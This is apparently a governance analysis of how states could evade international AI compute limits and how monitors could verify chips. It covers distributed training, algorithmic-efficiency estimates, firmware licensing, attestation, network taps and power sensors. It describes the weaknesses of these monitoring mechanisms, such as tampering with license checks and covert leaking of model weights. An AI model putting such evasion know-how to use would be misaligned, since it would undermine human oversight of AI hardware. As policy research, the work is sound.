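A state's uncovered chips might be spread across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, in which one company links several of its own data centers, from "decentralised" training, in which volunteers pool their machines over the internet without central control. Companies already do distributed training. Google, for example, trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers joined by its own fast network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although Epoch expects developers to enlarge single sites first.

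Training over ordinary internet links is harder. In standard training, all the chips combine their results after every batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over a 60-megabit connection would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their copies, and they compress the data sent between sites. In the experiments that introduced DiLoCo, one such method, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

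The loss grows with the number of sites. Training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. If a state split 10,000 H100s among eight sites, 90 days of training would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site, which is still above the threshold for Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban.

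Actual training runs over slow links have been much smaller. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, which Rahman describes as the largest published DiLoCo-type run, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Both are below the threshold of even the strictest ban. However, Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralized runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP within months of Covenant-72B.

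Epoch AI doubts that decentralized developers will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. That reason largely doesn't apply to a state that already has a stockpile. For such a state, Epoch AI's more relevant conclusion is that slow links probably do not rule out training at frontier scale, though nobody has tested all the methods together at that size.

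Rahman goes further and concludes from a simulation that training across small sites could exceed every compute threshold now proposed or in force. The simulation is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number of copies. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern with a simpler example: 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000. If splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, they write, a government determined to cheat could easily pay. They conclude that monitors should track chips rather than look only for big buildings. An accurate chip count offers some protection against a split run, which wastes computation and so needs more chips than a run at a single site.

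### Consumer graphics cards

Video-game graphics cards do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators. Aarne and Petrie concede that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-center chips, and arguably offer more for the money. They would still exempt consumer cards from carrying FlexHEG if governments make some effort to prevent stockpiling and to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters.

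Part of their argument is that there are too few cards for a large hidden cluster, and that a buyer who took a big share of the supply would attract attention. They expect states and large companies not to try, since inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice. Small groups could still collect some cards, but would have little to run on them if FlexHEG kept the weights of powerful models from leaking. Recalling the cards already sold would be impractical, so they think the drawbacks of restricting new ones would outweigh the benefits.

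The argument applies better to criminals than to governments. To check for stockpiling, Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to document a random sample of sales, but they acknowledge elsewhere that a government may be able to make its companies falsify records. The point about leaked weights does not apply to models whose developers have published the weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly available.

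Aarne and Petrie also think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a model near the state of the art on a large number of home computers. There is little evidence against this so far. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a volunteer network, using a method that divides the model so that each device needs little memory. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of small actors could train capable models if developers broke training into pieces that suit consumer hardware, but this remains an aim without a frontier-scale result. Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as an upper range. At its peak speed, the project could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, as much as it took to train GPT-4, if slow links wasted none of it.

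A state could also gather its cards in one building, where links are faster than between people's homes. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to discover a large collection like this, but warn that monitoring consumer hardware would intrude on privacy. Scher and colleagues define a cluster by its total computing speed, so their rules would cover a room of gaming cards that together are faster than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that monitors could track all new AI chips, but their analysis leaves out consumer cards.

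### Fine-tuning and running existing models

A state that already has a capable model can improve it by fine-tuning, which means training it further, for instance on examples of a particular task. This takes far less computation than training a new model. Scher and colleagues would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models, and apply this lower limit to any model that predates the agreement. A group of 32 H100s could reach the lower limit in 90 days. Sixteen H100s, the most that could stay unmonitored in one place, would need about six months.

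Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scores, is also easy to spread over separate sites. Most of the work is generating attempted answers, and the machines doing it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated answers did four times as much computation as those that updated the model.

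Running a model has no natural compute threshold, because the total depends on how many copies run and for how long. The minimum number of chips depends mostly on how much memory the model needs. A small model runs on a laptop, while one with 405 billion parameters, compressed to 8 bits per parameter, takes up 405 gigabytes and fits on six H100s.

A state with enough chips to train a large model can also use them to run many copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. To train Llama 3.1 405B in 90 days, a state would need roughly 12,000 H100s at 40% utilization. Those chips could then run about 75,000 copies, each producing 20 tokens per second, for a total of about 1.5 million tokens per second. This assumes only 10% utilization, because chips often wait for memory when they generate text. Under the same assumptions,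 100 H100s could run about 600 copies.

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop anyone from training dangerous models. They warn that if a model already existed that could cause catastrophic harm just by being run, controls would also have to cover its use and would be more invasive.

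## How better algorithms shrink the number of chips needed

A stock of 10,000 uncovered H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That amount stays fixed, but the model a state could train with it keeps improving because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. A stock too small to matter when an agreement begins may be large enough to matter a few years later, even if the state never adds a chip.

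### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a given level of AI capability takes less computation to reach. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses an improvement as a multiplier. If an old training method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f. With a gain of 3, a state can get the old result from a third of the chips, or keep all its chips and get a result that used to take three times as many.

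The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because most estimates also include gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead for this reason.

A state can use a better training method on chips it already has, including those made before any mechanism existed. It benefits from faster chips, which do more FLOP per second, only if it can obtain them.

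Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would, though each answer takes much more computation. Efficiency estimates often mix gains from better training with gains from extra computation at run time, because they use a model's score at the highest reasoning setting but count only the computation used to train it.

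### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The most familiar estimate is that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues derived it in 2024 from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's team found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000 times. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text.

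Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year by another method. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place all the models on one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training computation, k is how strongly capability responds to more computation, and b is the quality of the training method. Estimating k takes models of different sizes that share one method, and only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with 12 models in total. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

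The result depends heavily on those 12 models. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives about 20 times a year, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who is also the first author of the draft agreement with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. He measured catch-up, meaning how fast the computation needed for a capability falls once some developer has reached it. For each of several levels on a benchmark index, he found the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them and drew a trend line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line showed the computation needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment gave a factor of about 60.

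Some of those lines pass through only two or three models, and their slopes range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. In one case, Grok 3 reached a level with a very large training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computation, although methods had not improved that much in a week. After allowing for such problems and for other research, Scher estimates 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

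Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, thinks that Scher's method overestimates catch-up, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and reasoning models move some computation from training to use. But he agrees that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up. Their forecasts differed less than their argument suggests. Scher expected the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, to fall about 20-fold in a year, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

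Scher and the *Rosetta Stone* study also differ over distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training computation. The *Rosetta Stone* study leaves distilled models out of its main estimate because their training computation doesn't include what was used to train the larger model. Scher keeps them in, which is the better choice for judging a state that wants to catch up and can query or download someone else's model. But this choice explains little of the gap between the estimates of 6 and 60 times a year because, as Scher notes, the study found similar results when it included distilled models. With a method close to Scher's, the study's median was about 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400.

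Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". It also points out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are not very different.

One explanation for this progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They credit data with most of the improvement, but warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered.

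The other explanation is that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training language models of up to 29 million parameters with and without the main inventions of the period. At that small scale, the inventions they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times, and adding published estimates for others kept the total below 100 times. But the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a growing advantage over the older LSTM design as runs got larger.

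They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from adopting the Transformer and from better balancing model size against the amount of training text, two changes that help more as training compute grows. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, and the study covers nothing after 2023. The result is compatible with Patel and Han's because Patel and Han's comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and so excludes the gain from adopting that design.

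### From 320,000 chips to 10,000

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, which would take about 320,000 H100s running for 90 days. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, a smaller stock that can do C₁ FLOP in 90 days reaches the capability after

t = ln(10²⁷ / C₁) / ln(a)

years. For 10,000 H100s, the requirement has to fall by a factor of about 32. The table gives the wait for several stocks. It includes a rate of 1.5 times a year, which is Rahman's assumption for a world under a strict agreement.

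| H100s | a = 1.5 | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 years | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 years | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 years | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 24.5 years | 9.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a tenfold smaller stock of chips gives the other parties 2.1 more years. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it gives them less than seven months. If the faster estimates are right, finding most of a hidden stockpile delays the danger only briefly.

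The calculation assumes that the rate is constant over time and the same for small and large runs. If gains are smaller for smaller runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the bottom rows are too pessimistic. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate only about a 20-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 1.3 times a year.

Which column applies also depends on whether anyone has already built a model with the capability. If such a model exists and the state can train on its outputs, the catch-up rates of 16 to 60 apply. If no such model exists, the state would have to rely on the slower kind of progress, for which 3 to 10 is a more reasonable range. Epoch AI points out that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't take them beyond the best model available.

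Running a finished model is getting cheaper as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that the cost falls about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributes most of the fall to distillation. A hidden stock of chips could therefore run more copies of an equally capable model each year.

### Governing a moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie reply to critics of compute limits who make this argument that an improvement that lets a small cluster do more usually lets a large one do more too. Whoever has the most computation should therefore stay ahead, even as everyone's capabilities grow. By the time a dangerous capability takes little computation to achieve, those with the most computation will have had it for a while and used it to build defenses. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement needs to govern only the most capable models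 of the day and does not have to maintain a fixed limit forever.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this process. The access effect lets more actors reach a given capability as its cost falls. The performance effect lets each actor get more out of the computation it already has.

The claim that large developers stay ahead is well supported as long as they keep growing. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year and the hidden stock stays the same, a 32-fold gap in computation becomes 160-fold after one year and about 800-fold after two. Methods that help more at larger scale would widen the gap further. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier models improve by about 0.55 units a year, while better methods alone would add about 0.3 at constant computation. A state with a fixed stock would therefore fall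 behind by about a quarter of a unit each year, even with access to every new method.

The claim about defenses is weaker. A lead is useful only if defenders can turn it into protection before the capability spreads, and the table shows how long they have. If algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year, a capability that initially needs 10²⁷ FLOP can be developed with 1,000 H100s after 3.2 years. That may be long enough to fix software vulnerabilities that a new model can find, but too short to build vaccine factories or protect a whole population against a new pathogen. Aarne and Petrie concede that even small amounts of computation might be a serious threat, in which case they would rely on police and intelligence agencies equipped with better AI.

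### When the frontier stands still

Their reply assumes that the parties to the agreement keep advancing. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop that advance, possibly for decades, while people go on using current AI systems. In 90 days, a state with 10,000 hidden H100s could do about 31 times as much training computation as the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit allows anyone else.

At first the others would still have better models, since models trained before the agreement may have used far more computation. But under a freeze, that lead would stop growing. If the best existing model took 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year, the hidden project would catch up with everyone else in 1.9 years, according to the table. Without a freeze, it would by then only match what the leaders' models could do 1.9 years earlier.

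After that point the cheating state would be ahead. If its methods improved as fast as the world's did before the agreement, it would gain about 0.3 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale while everyone else made no progress. GPT-5 is about 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, so an equally large advance would take about three and a half years. Across Ho and colleagues' full range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, it would take between about two and ten years.

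The law-abiding states would still have far more chips for running existing models, and could use them to work on defenses. If they discovered the project, they could also resume training with many times its computation. That threat would have little effect if they discovered the project only after its model was finished. Finding chips outside the agreement therefore matters more under a freeze than under an agreement that lets the leaders keep training.

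### Lowering the thresholds

Scher and colleagues expect efficiency to keep rising. They note that a model trained at their limit when the agreement starts could be much more capable than one trained at the same limit today, and they allow the parties to change the thresholds later. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall as fast as the computation needed to reach that capability. If that computation fell tenfold each year, a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² FLOP after two years, which is the draft's current threshold for monitoring training.

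The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and that limit may have to shrink as fast as the computation needed. If both fall by a factor of 3 each year, the limit reaches a single chip, the lowest it can go, after 2.5 years. At a factor of 10, it takes 1.2 years. By then, the search for hidden facilities would have passed what Koopmanschap and Barten call its "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which a policy stops working.

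Negotiation might also be too slow. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate the limits continuously, and to tighten those on clusters without FlexHEG if such clusters prove more dangerous than expected. But each change needs some form of consensus, and a state that profits from the current limit has a reason to delay. If the parties meet once a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a limit that was right at one meeting is six times too loose by the next. If the limit instead fell on a schedule unless the parties agreed to suspend the reductions, the states that want to keep it high would have to secure that agreement.

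Aarne and Petrie also suggest registering chips at a fairly low performance level from the start, since a registry is cheap and makes it easier to extend oversight later. This helps with chips whose owners declare them. For undeclared chips, a lower threshold only turns a previously harmless stock into a violation that inspectors have to find.

### Limiting research

Slower algorithmic progress would limit what both hidden and declared chips can do. In the table, cutting the rate from 6-fold to 1.5-fold a year lengthens the time until only 10,000 H100s are needed from 1.9 years to 8.6. To slow progress, Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the ban.

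A milder measure would ban only publication and let research continue. A hidden project could then no longer copy new results from papers and would have to discover or steal them. The ban would not affect methods that are already public, nor would it prevent distillation from models that anyone can download.

Research is harder to track than chips because an idea can be recorded in a notebook, and much of the work that improves training data looks like ordinary data processing, such as filtering web pages. If Patel and Han are right that data has driven most of the recent gains in pretraining, a ban on new model designs alone would not cover the larger source of progress.

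The limits on computation might by themselves slow research. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the most valuable improvements show their worth only at large scale, researchers without large clusters will struggle to recognize and exploit them. But the draft by Scher and colleagues allows runs of up to 10²² FLOP without approval. That is close to the 2023 budget for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain, so researchers could still measure the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM without approval. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could run 625 such experiments at once, each on 16 chips for 18 days, but those chips could not be used to train a forbidden model at the same time.

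Recent experience also suggests that progress might continue. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the likelier cause.

Research restrictions would be hardest to enforce if AI systems did the research. Interviews reveal little about a project with few human researchers, and a hidden stock of chips large enough to train a big model can also run tens of thousands of copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an extreme case in which better AI produces better methods, which produce still better AI, and capability rises very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. This loop speeds up if efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, and dies out if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of that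 threshold, and most of them ignore the possibility that progress needs ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter tentatively argues against an explosion for this reason, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year of automating AI research at around 15%. With a gain of that size, a single H100 could do as much in 90 days as 100,000 H100s can today.

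## Adding controls to chips already in use

Limits on AI research would be hard to enforce, so an agreement also has to deal with older chips. Once the owner has declared these chips, the parties can destroy them, keep them switched off or retrofit them. Retrofitting means adding monitoring or control to a chip or data center already in use, and it could be much faster than waiting for new chips to replace the old ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of their design to displace other chips in frontier AI work.

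The added control can be software or firmware on the chip, a device attached to the chip or its server, or equipment around the whole cluster. Controls further from the chip work with more chip models and are easier for a suspicious state to inspect, but they show less precisely what the chip computed.

### Firmware that needs a license

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and manages its basic functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a firmware update that would make an AI chip stop working unless it regularly received a new license. Each license is a small file that lets one specific chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week.

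When the chip starts, it looks for a new license file. It checks that the file names this chip, that a regulator has signed it, and that the license number is higher than any the chip has used so far. The chip then records the number and, as it works, counts down the cycles the license allows. At zero it halts until it gets another license. The owner can load the file by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection.

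This mechanism can switch a chip off, but it cannot detect whether a computation is permitted. To enforce a training limit with it, regulators would have to withhold the chip's next license until they had separate evidence of what the chip had been used for.

The design relies on three security features. Secure boot makes the chip refuse any firmware that the chip's manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the license check. The chip also needs permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, or the owner could use one license repeatedly.

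Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the chip has suitable memory too. He could not tell how much of that memory is unused, but thinks it might be only tens or hundreds of bits. If each weekly license used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Regulators could issue longer licenses, but a chip would then keep running for longer after they decided to stop it.

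Petrie estimates three months to develop a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and twelve until deployment. Nvidia would have to cooperate, because its chips accept only firmware that it has signed. Nvidia set some precedent in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Licensing is still only a proposal, but Petrie thinks it would probably be simpler than the mining restriction, because the chip would not have to recognize a type of work.

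A state with physical access to its chips could probably defeat the license check on some of them. Petrie expects this to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think current chips are probably not secure against a state, and would use firmware-based tracking only to supplement other checks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends similar firmware against smuggling and predicts that it would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not eliminate them.

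### Signed records from the chip

Some recent chips can already produce evidence about the software they run. With confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, a process called attestation. Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its AI chips with the H100, so this method does not work on the older A100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei and Google have also built or announced versions of confidential computing.

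Two start-ups, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing ways to use these signatures to document how a developer trained a model. The hardware signs a record of the software loaded at the start and of the code and data added later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that they match the signatures. This is good evidence that a declared training run happened as described, but it does not show what else the chip did, because a developer can run other software without the record-keeping. Baker and colleagues outline firmware that would make the records complete by preventing the chip from running without producing one, but this would need a secure boot that nobody could secretly disable.

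The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests without exposing private material. The technology was less mature for large training runs. *Technical Options* reports that in April 2025 Nvidia offered it only in an early version that worked within a single server. Nvidia also did not claim that the technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

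In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider existing confidential computing one of two workable routes to verification. They think it could spread quickly because leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues trust it less, noting that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of it. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent parts of the hardware, so removing them means replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

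### Devices inside the server

A separate device avoids some of these problems because its designers can put security before speed and publish the whole design. It can also be small and simple enough for both sides to inspect. *Technical Options* considers several ways to retrofit a guarantee processor, the chip that checks the accelerator's work in the FlexHEG proposal. It could go in a spare expansion slot, replace the server's management module, or be part of the network card that connects the server to the rest of the cluster.

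The network card is the study's preferred option because data must pass through it to reach other servers. A device in an expansion slot can read the accelerator's memory but depends on other components to deliver the contents unaltered. Network cards are also replaceable and work with many kinds of accelerator, so one design could fit accelerators from several generations and manufacturers.

However, only a small part of a chip's data passes through its network card. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and up to 900 with neighboring chips, but only 128 over the link that leads to the wider network. To cover the rest, *Technical Options* proposes that the owner's software declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would then read samples of the memory and repeat some of the calculations. Nvidia's confidential computing blocked this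 kind of memory access in 2025, so Nvidia might have to change its system before a chip could use confidential computing and these checks together.

The devices that count the computation behind a model would also have to detect when a half-finished model leaves the cluster and comes back as new data, because otherwise the count would restart at zero. *Technical Options* suggests delaying data that enters the cluster unless an auditor has vouched for its source. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

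Existing chips also need a different secure enclosure. Built-in fuses that disable the accelerator require a new chip design, but a capacitor could destroy an existing chip by sending too much voltage through its circuits. A simpler, tamper-evident enclosure would only show that someone had opened it, for example with a broken seal.

Cooling and repairs make enclosures harder to use. Air or liquid has to carry away as much as 1,200 watts per chip in recent models, and technicians need to replace broken parts. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, an enclosure around eight H100s would have a failure about every nine months. If technicians had to open it each time, inspectors would need to watch many legitimate repairs to be sure none hid tampering. Spare chips inside the enclosure would let it stay closed longer.

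*Technical Options* proposes a development program costing $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, including 2 to 10 for a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years. Deployment could happen within two to four years if the parts are easy to fit to modern hardware, but would otherwise have to wait for new accelerators. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then retrofit.

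Harack and colleagues say that some devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install. They have narrow-purpose devices in mind, while *Technical Options* describes a full system that checks computations automatically, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues also say that the cost and difficulty of large-scale installation are largely unknown. All these estimates are for a serious, funded effort that has yet to begin. The FlexHEG retrofit is still a design, apart from a prototype that measures power use.

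### Equipment around the cluster

Monitors can also watch the data entering and leaving a cluster without modifying its servers. A network tap copies or records data as it passes through a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a tap for all the cables between a data center and the outside world. They designed it for clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators, and it would work with chips of any age.

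The device computes a hash of each group of messages and sends only the hash to the other side. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Nobody can practically recover the data from it, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. The owner stores the original messages. If the other side later asks about some of them, the owner must give a secure facility data that matches the hash. The facility then checks whether a declared computation produced that data.

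Neither state has to trust a processor the other supplied. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber without electronics, give each side its own copy of the signals, so each can check what the other's components are doing. The device also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of messages that could carry hidden information. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them so that neither side controls the result.

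A tap at the edge of the cluster is meant to stop the owner from getting the results of a forbidden computation out, but it cannot prevent the computation itself. It works only if inspectors are sure there is no other connection. Even then, some information could leak through the small, normal variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, 50,000 chips would take about nine days.

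The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, with parts costing less than labor. They have not tested the full design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-center link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times more. They note that other engineers have already built hardware that cleans up traffic at 100 gigabits per second.

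Taps between the servers would reveal more about the computation. But Baker and colleagues warn that recording everything the chips exchange would require redesigning the hardware next to them, some of which is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss more of the traffic.

#### Limiting the connections

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group keep their fast connections, but the link to other groups can carry only about as much data as a model needs to receive questions and send text answers. This physically restricts large training runs without requiring access to anyone's code. They think the change probably needs only minor modifications to existing equipment, along with inspections to make sure nobody adds a cable.

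A rough calculation shows why this could work. Under the assumptions used earlier for a model with 405 billion parameters, 128 H100s produce about 16,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, sending the answers takes 64 kilobytes per second. Over a link limited to that speed, sending one copy of the model's 810 gigabytes of weights would take nearly five months.

However, the limit has to be tight. Cankaya and colleagues note that services commonly add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token they stream to a user. A link with room for this packaging could carry the weights in about three days, so the owner would have to add the packaging outside the restricted link. Training methods that compress data and exchange it less often would weaken the limit further, and a service that produced images or video would need a much faster link.

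Each group could still train a small model alone. In 90 days, 128 H100s can do about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than half the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. They would reach that threshold in about seven and a half months.

#### Measuring power

Monitors can use power meters and other sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If a cluster uses more electricity than its declared work needs, or the work takes suspiciously long, the owner may be running something else. The sensors fit any chip and do not interfere with how it runs. Baker and colleagues say monitors might want one per chip for accurate results, but could use as few as one per server rack if they accepted larger errors.

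These measurements are imprecise even with many sensors. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to identify the type of work from power use alone if a state were trying to disguise it. They think the approach is more promising if monitors can briefly look at the code, because the monitors could then learn the pattern of power use for each declared task.

### Re-running declared work

Someone still has to check the evidence from sensors and taps against the owner's account. One method is to repeat parts of the declared work. During a training run, the owner saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the code and data. The other side picks random segments of the run, and a trusted facility repeats them to see whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. The method works for models trained on any chip, but the results may differ slightly if the facility uses a different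 kind of chip.

Neither state has to hand its secrets to the other. In Baker and colleagues' design, the checking side supplies and guards the computers, while the owner of the data controls everything that leaves the building. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides build and secure together. Such facilities would be much smaller than the clusters they check, because they repeat only a sample of the work. Repeating 1% of the work of 50,000 chips would take roughly 500 similar chips.

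The number of checks depends on how much cheating matters. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of records are false and 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting this. Fewer checks are enough to catch a large violation in a large cluster. In 90 days, 50,000 H100s can do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.6% of that capacity. If the owner disguised the run as ordinary work, about 500 checks would have the same chance of finding a false record.

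This calculation assumes that each check reliably exposes a false record. But the same computation can give slightly different results on different runs, because rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. Monitors who allow for these differences leave some room for cheating. Cankaya and colleagues report that this problem is shrinking. Many common systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, and in 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that makes results repeatable in a large modern model.

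An owner might also construct records that pass the check without doing the declared work. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such records among the unsolved problems. Re-running the declared work cannot detect work that the owner leaves out of the records, so they combine it with power measurements.

### A declared cluster of 50,000 H100s

Suppose a state declares a cluster of 50,000 H100s but distrusts Nvidia, perhaps because Nvidia is based in a rival country. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $1.5 billion. In 90 days the cluster could do more than twice as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, so the other parties have good reason to want it under control. The table compares how the two sides might view each measure.

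| Measure | Why the owner might refuse | Why the other side might doubt it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Outsiders could switch the cluster off | The owner has physical access to the chips | 12 months (Petrie) |
| Attestation | It relies on Nvidia's hardware and keys | Nvidia did not claim resistance to sophisticated tampering | Partly available |
| Guarantee processors and enclosures | A faulty or sabotaged device could stop work | The device sees only part of the computation | 2 to 4 years (*Technical Options*) |
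| Tap around the cluster | It must store its traffic for later checks | Forbidden work could continue inside | Months for a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Limited connections | Large permitted training runs become impractical | Efficient training methods need less data transfer | No firm estimate |
| Power sensors | They might reveal sensitive activity | Small amounts of work could go unnoticed | Perhaps several months for simple devices (Harack and colleagues) |
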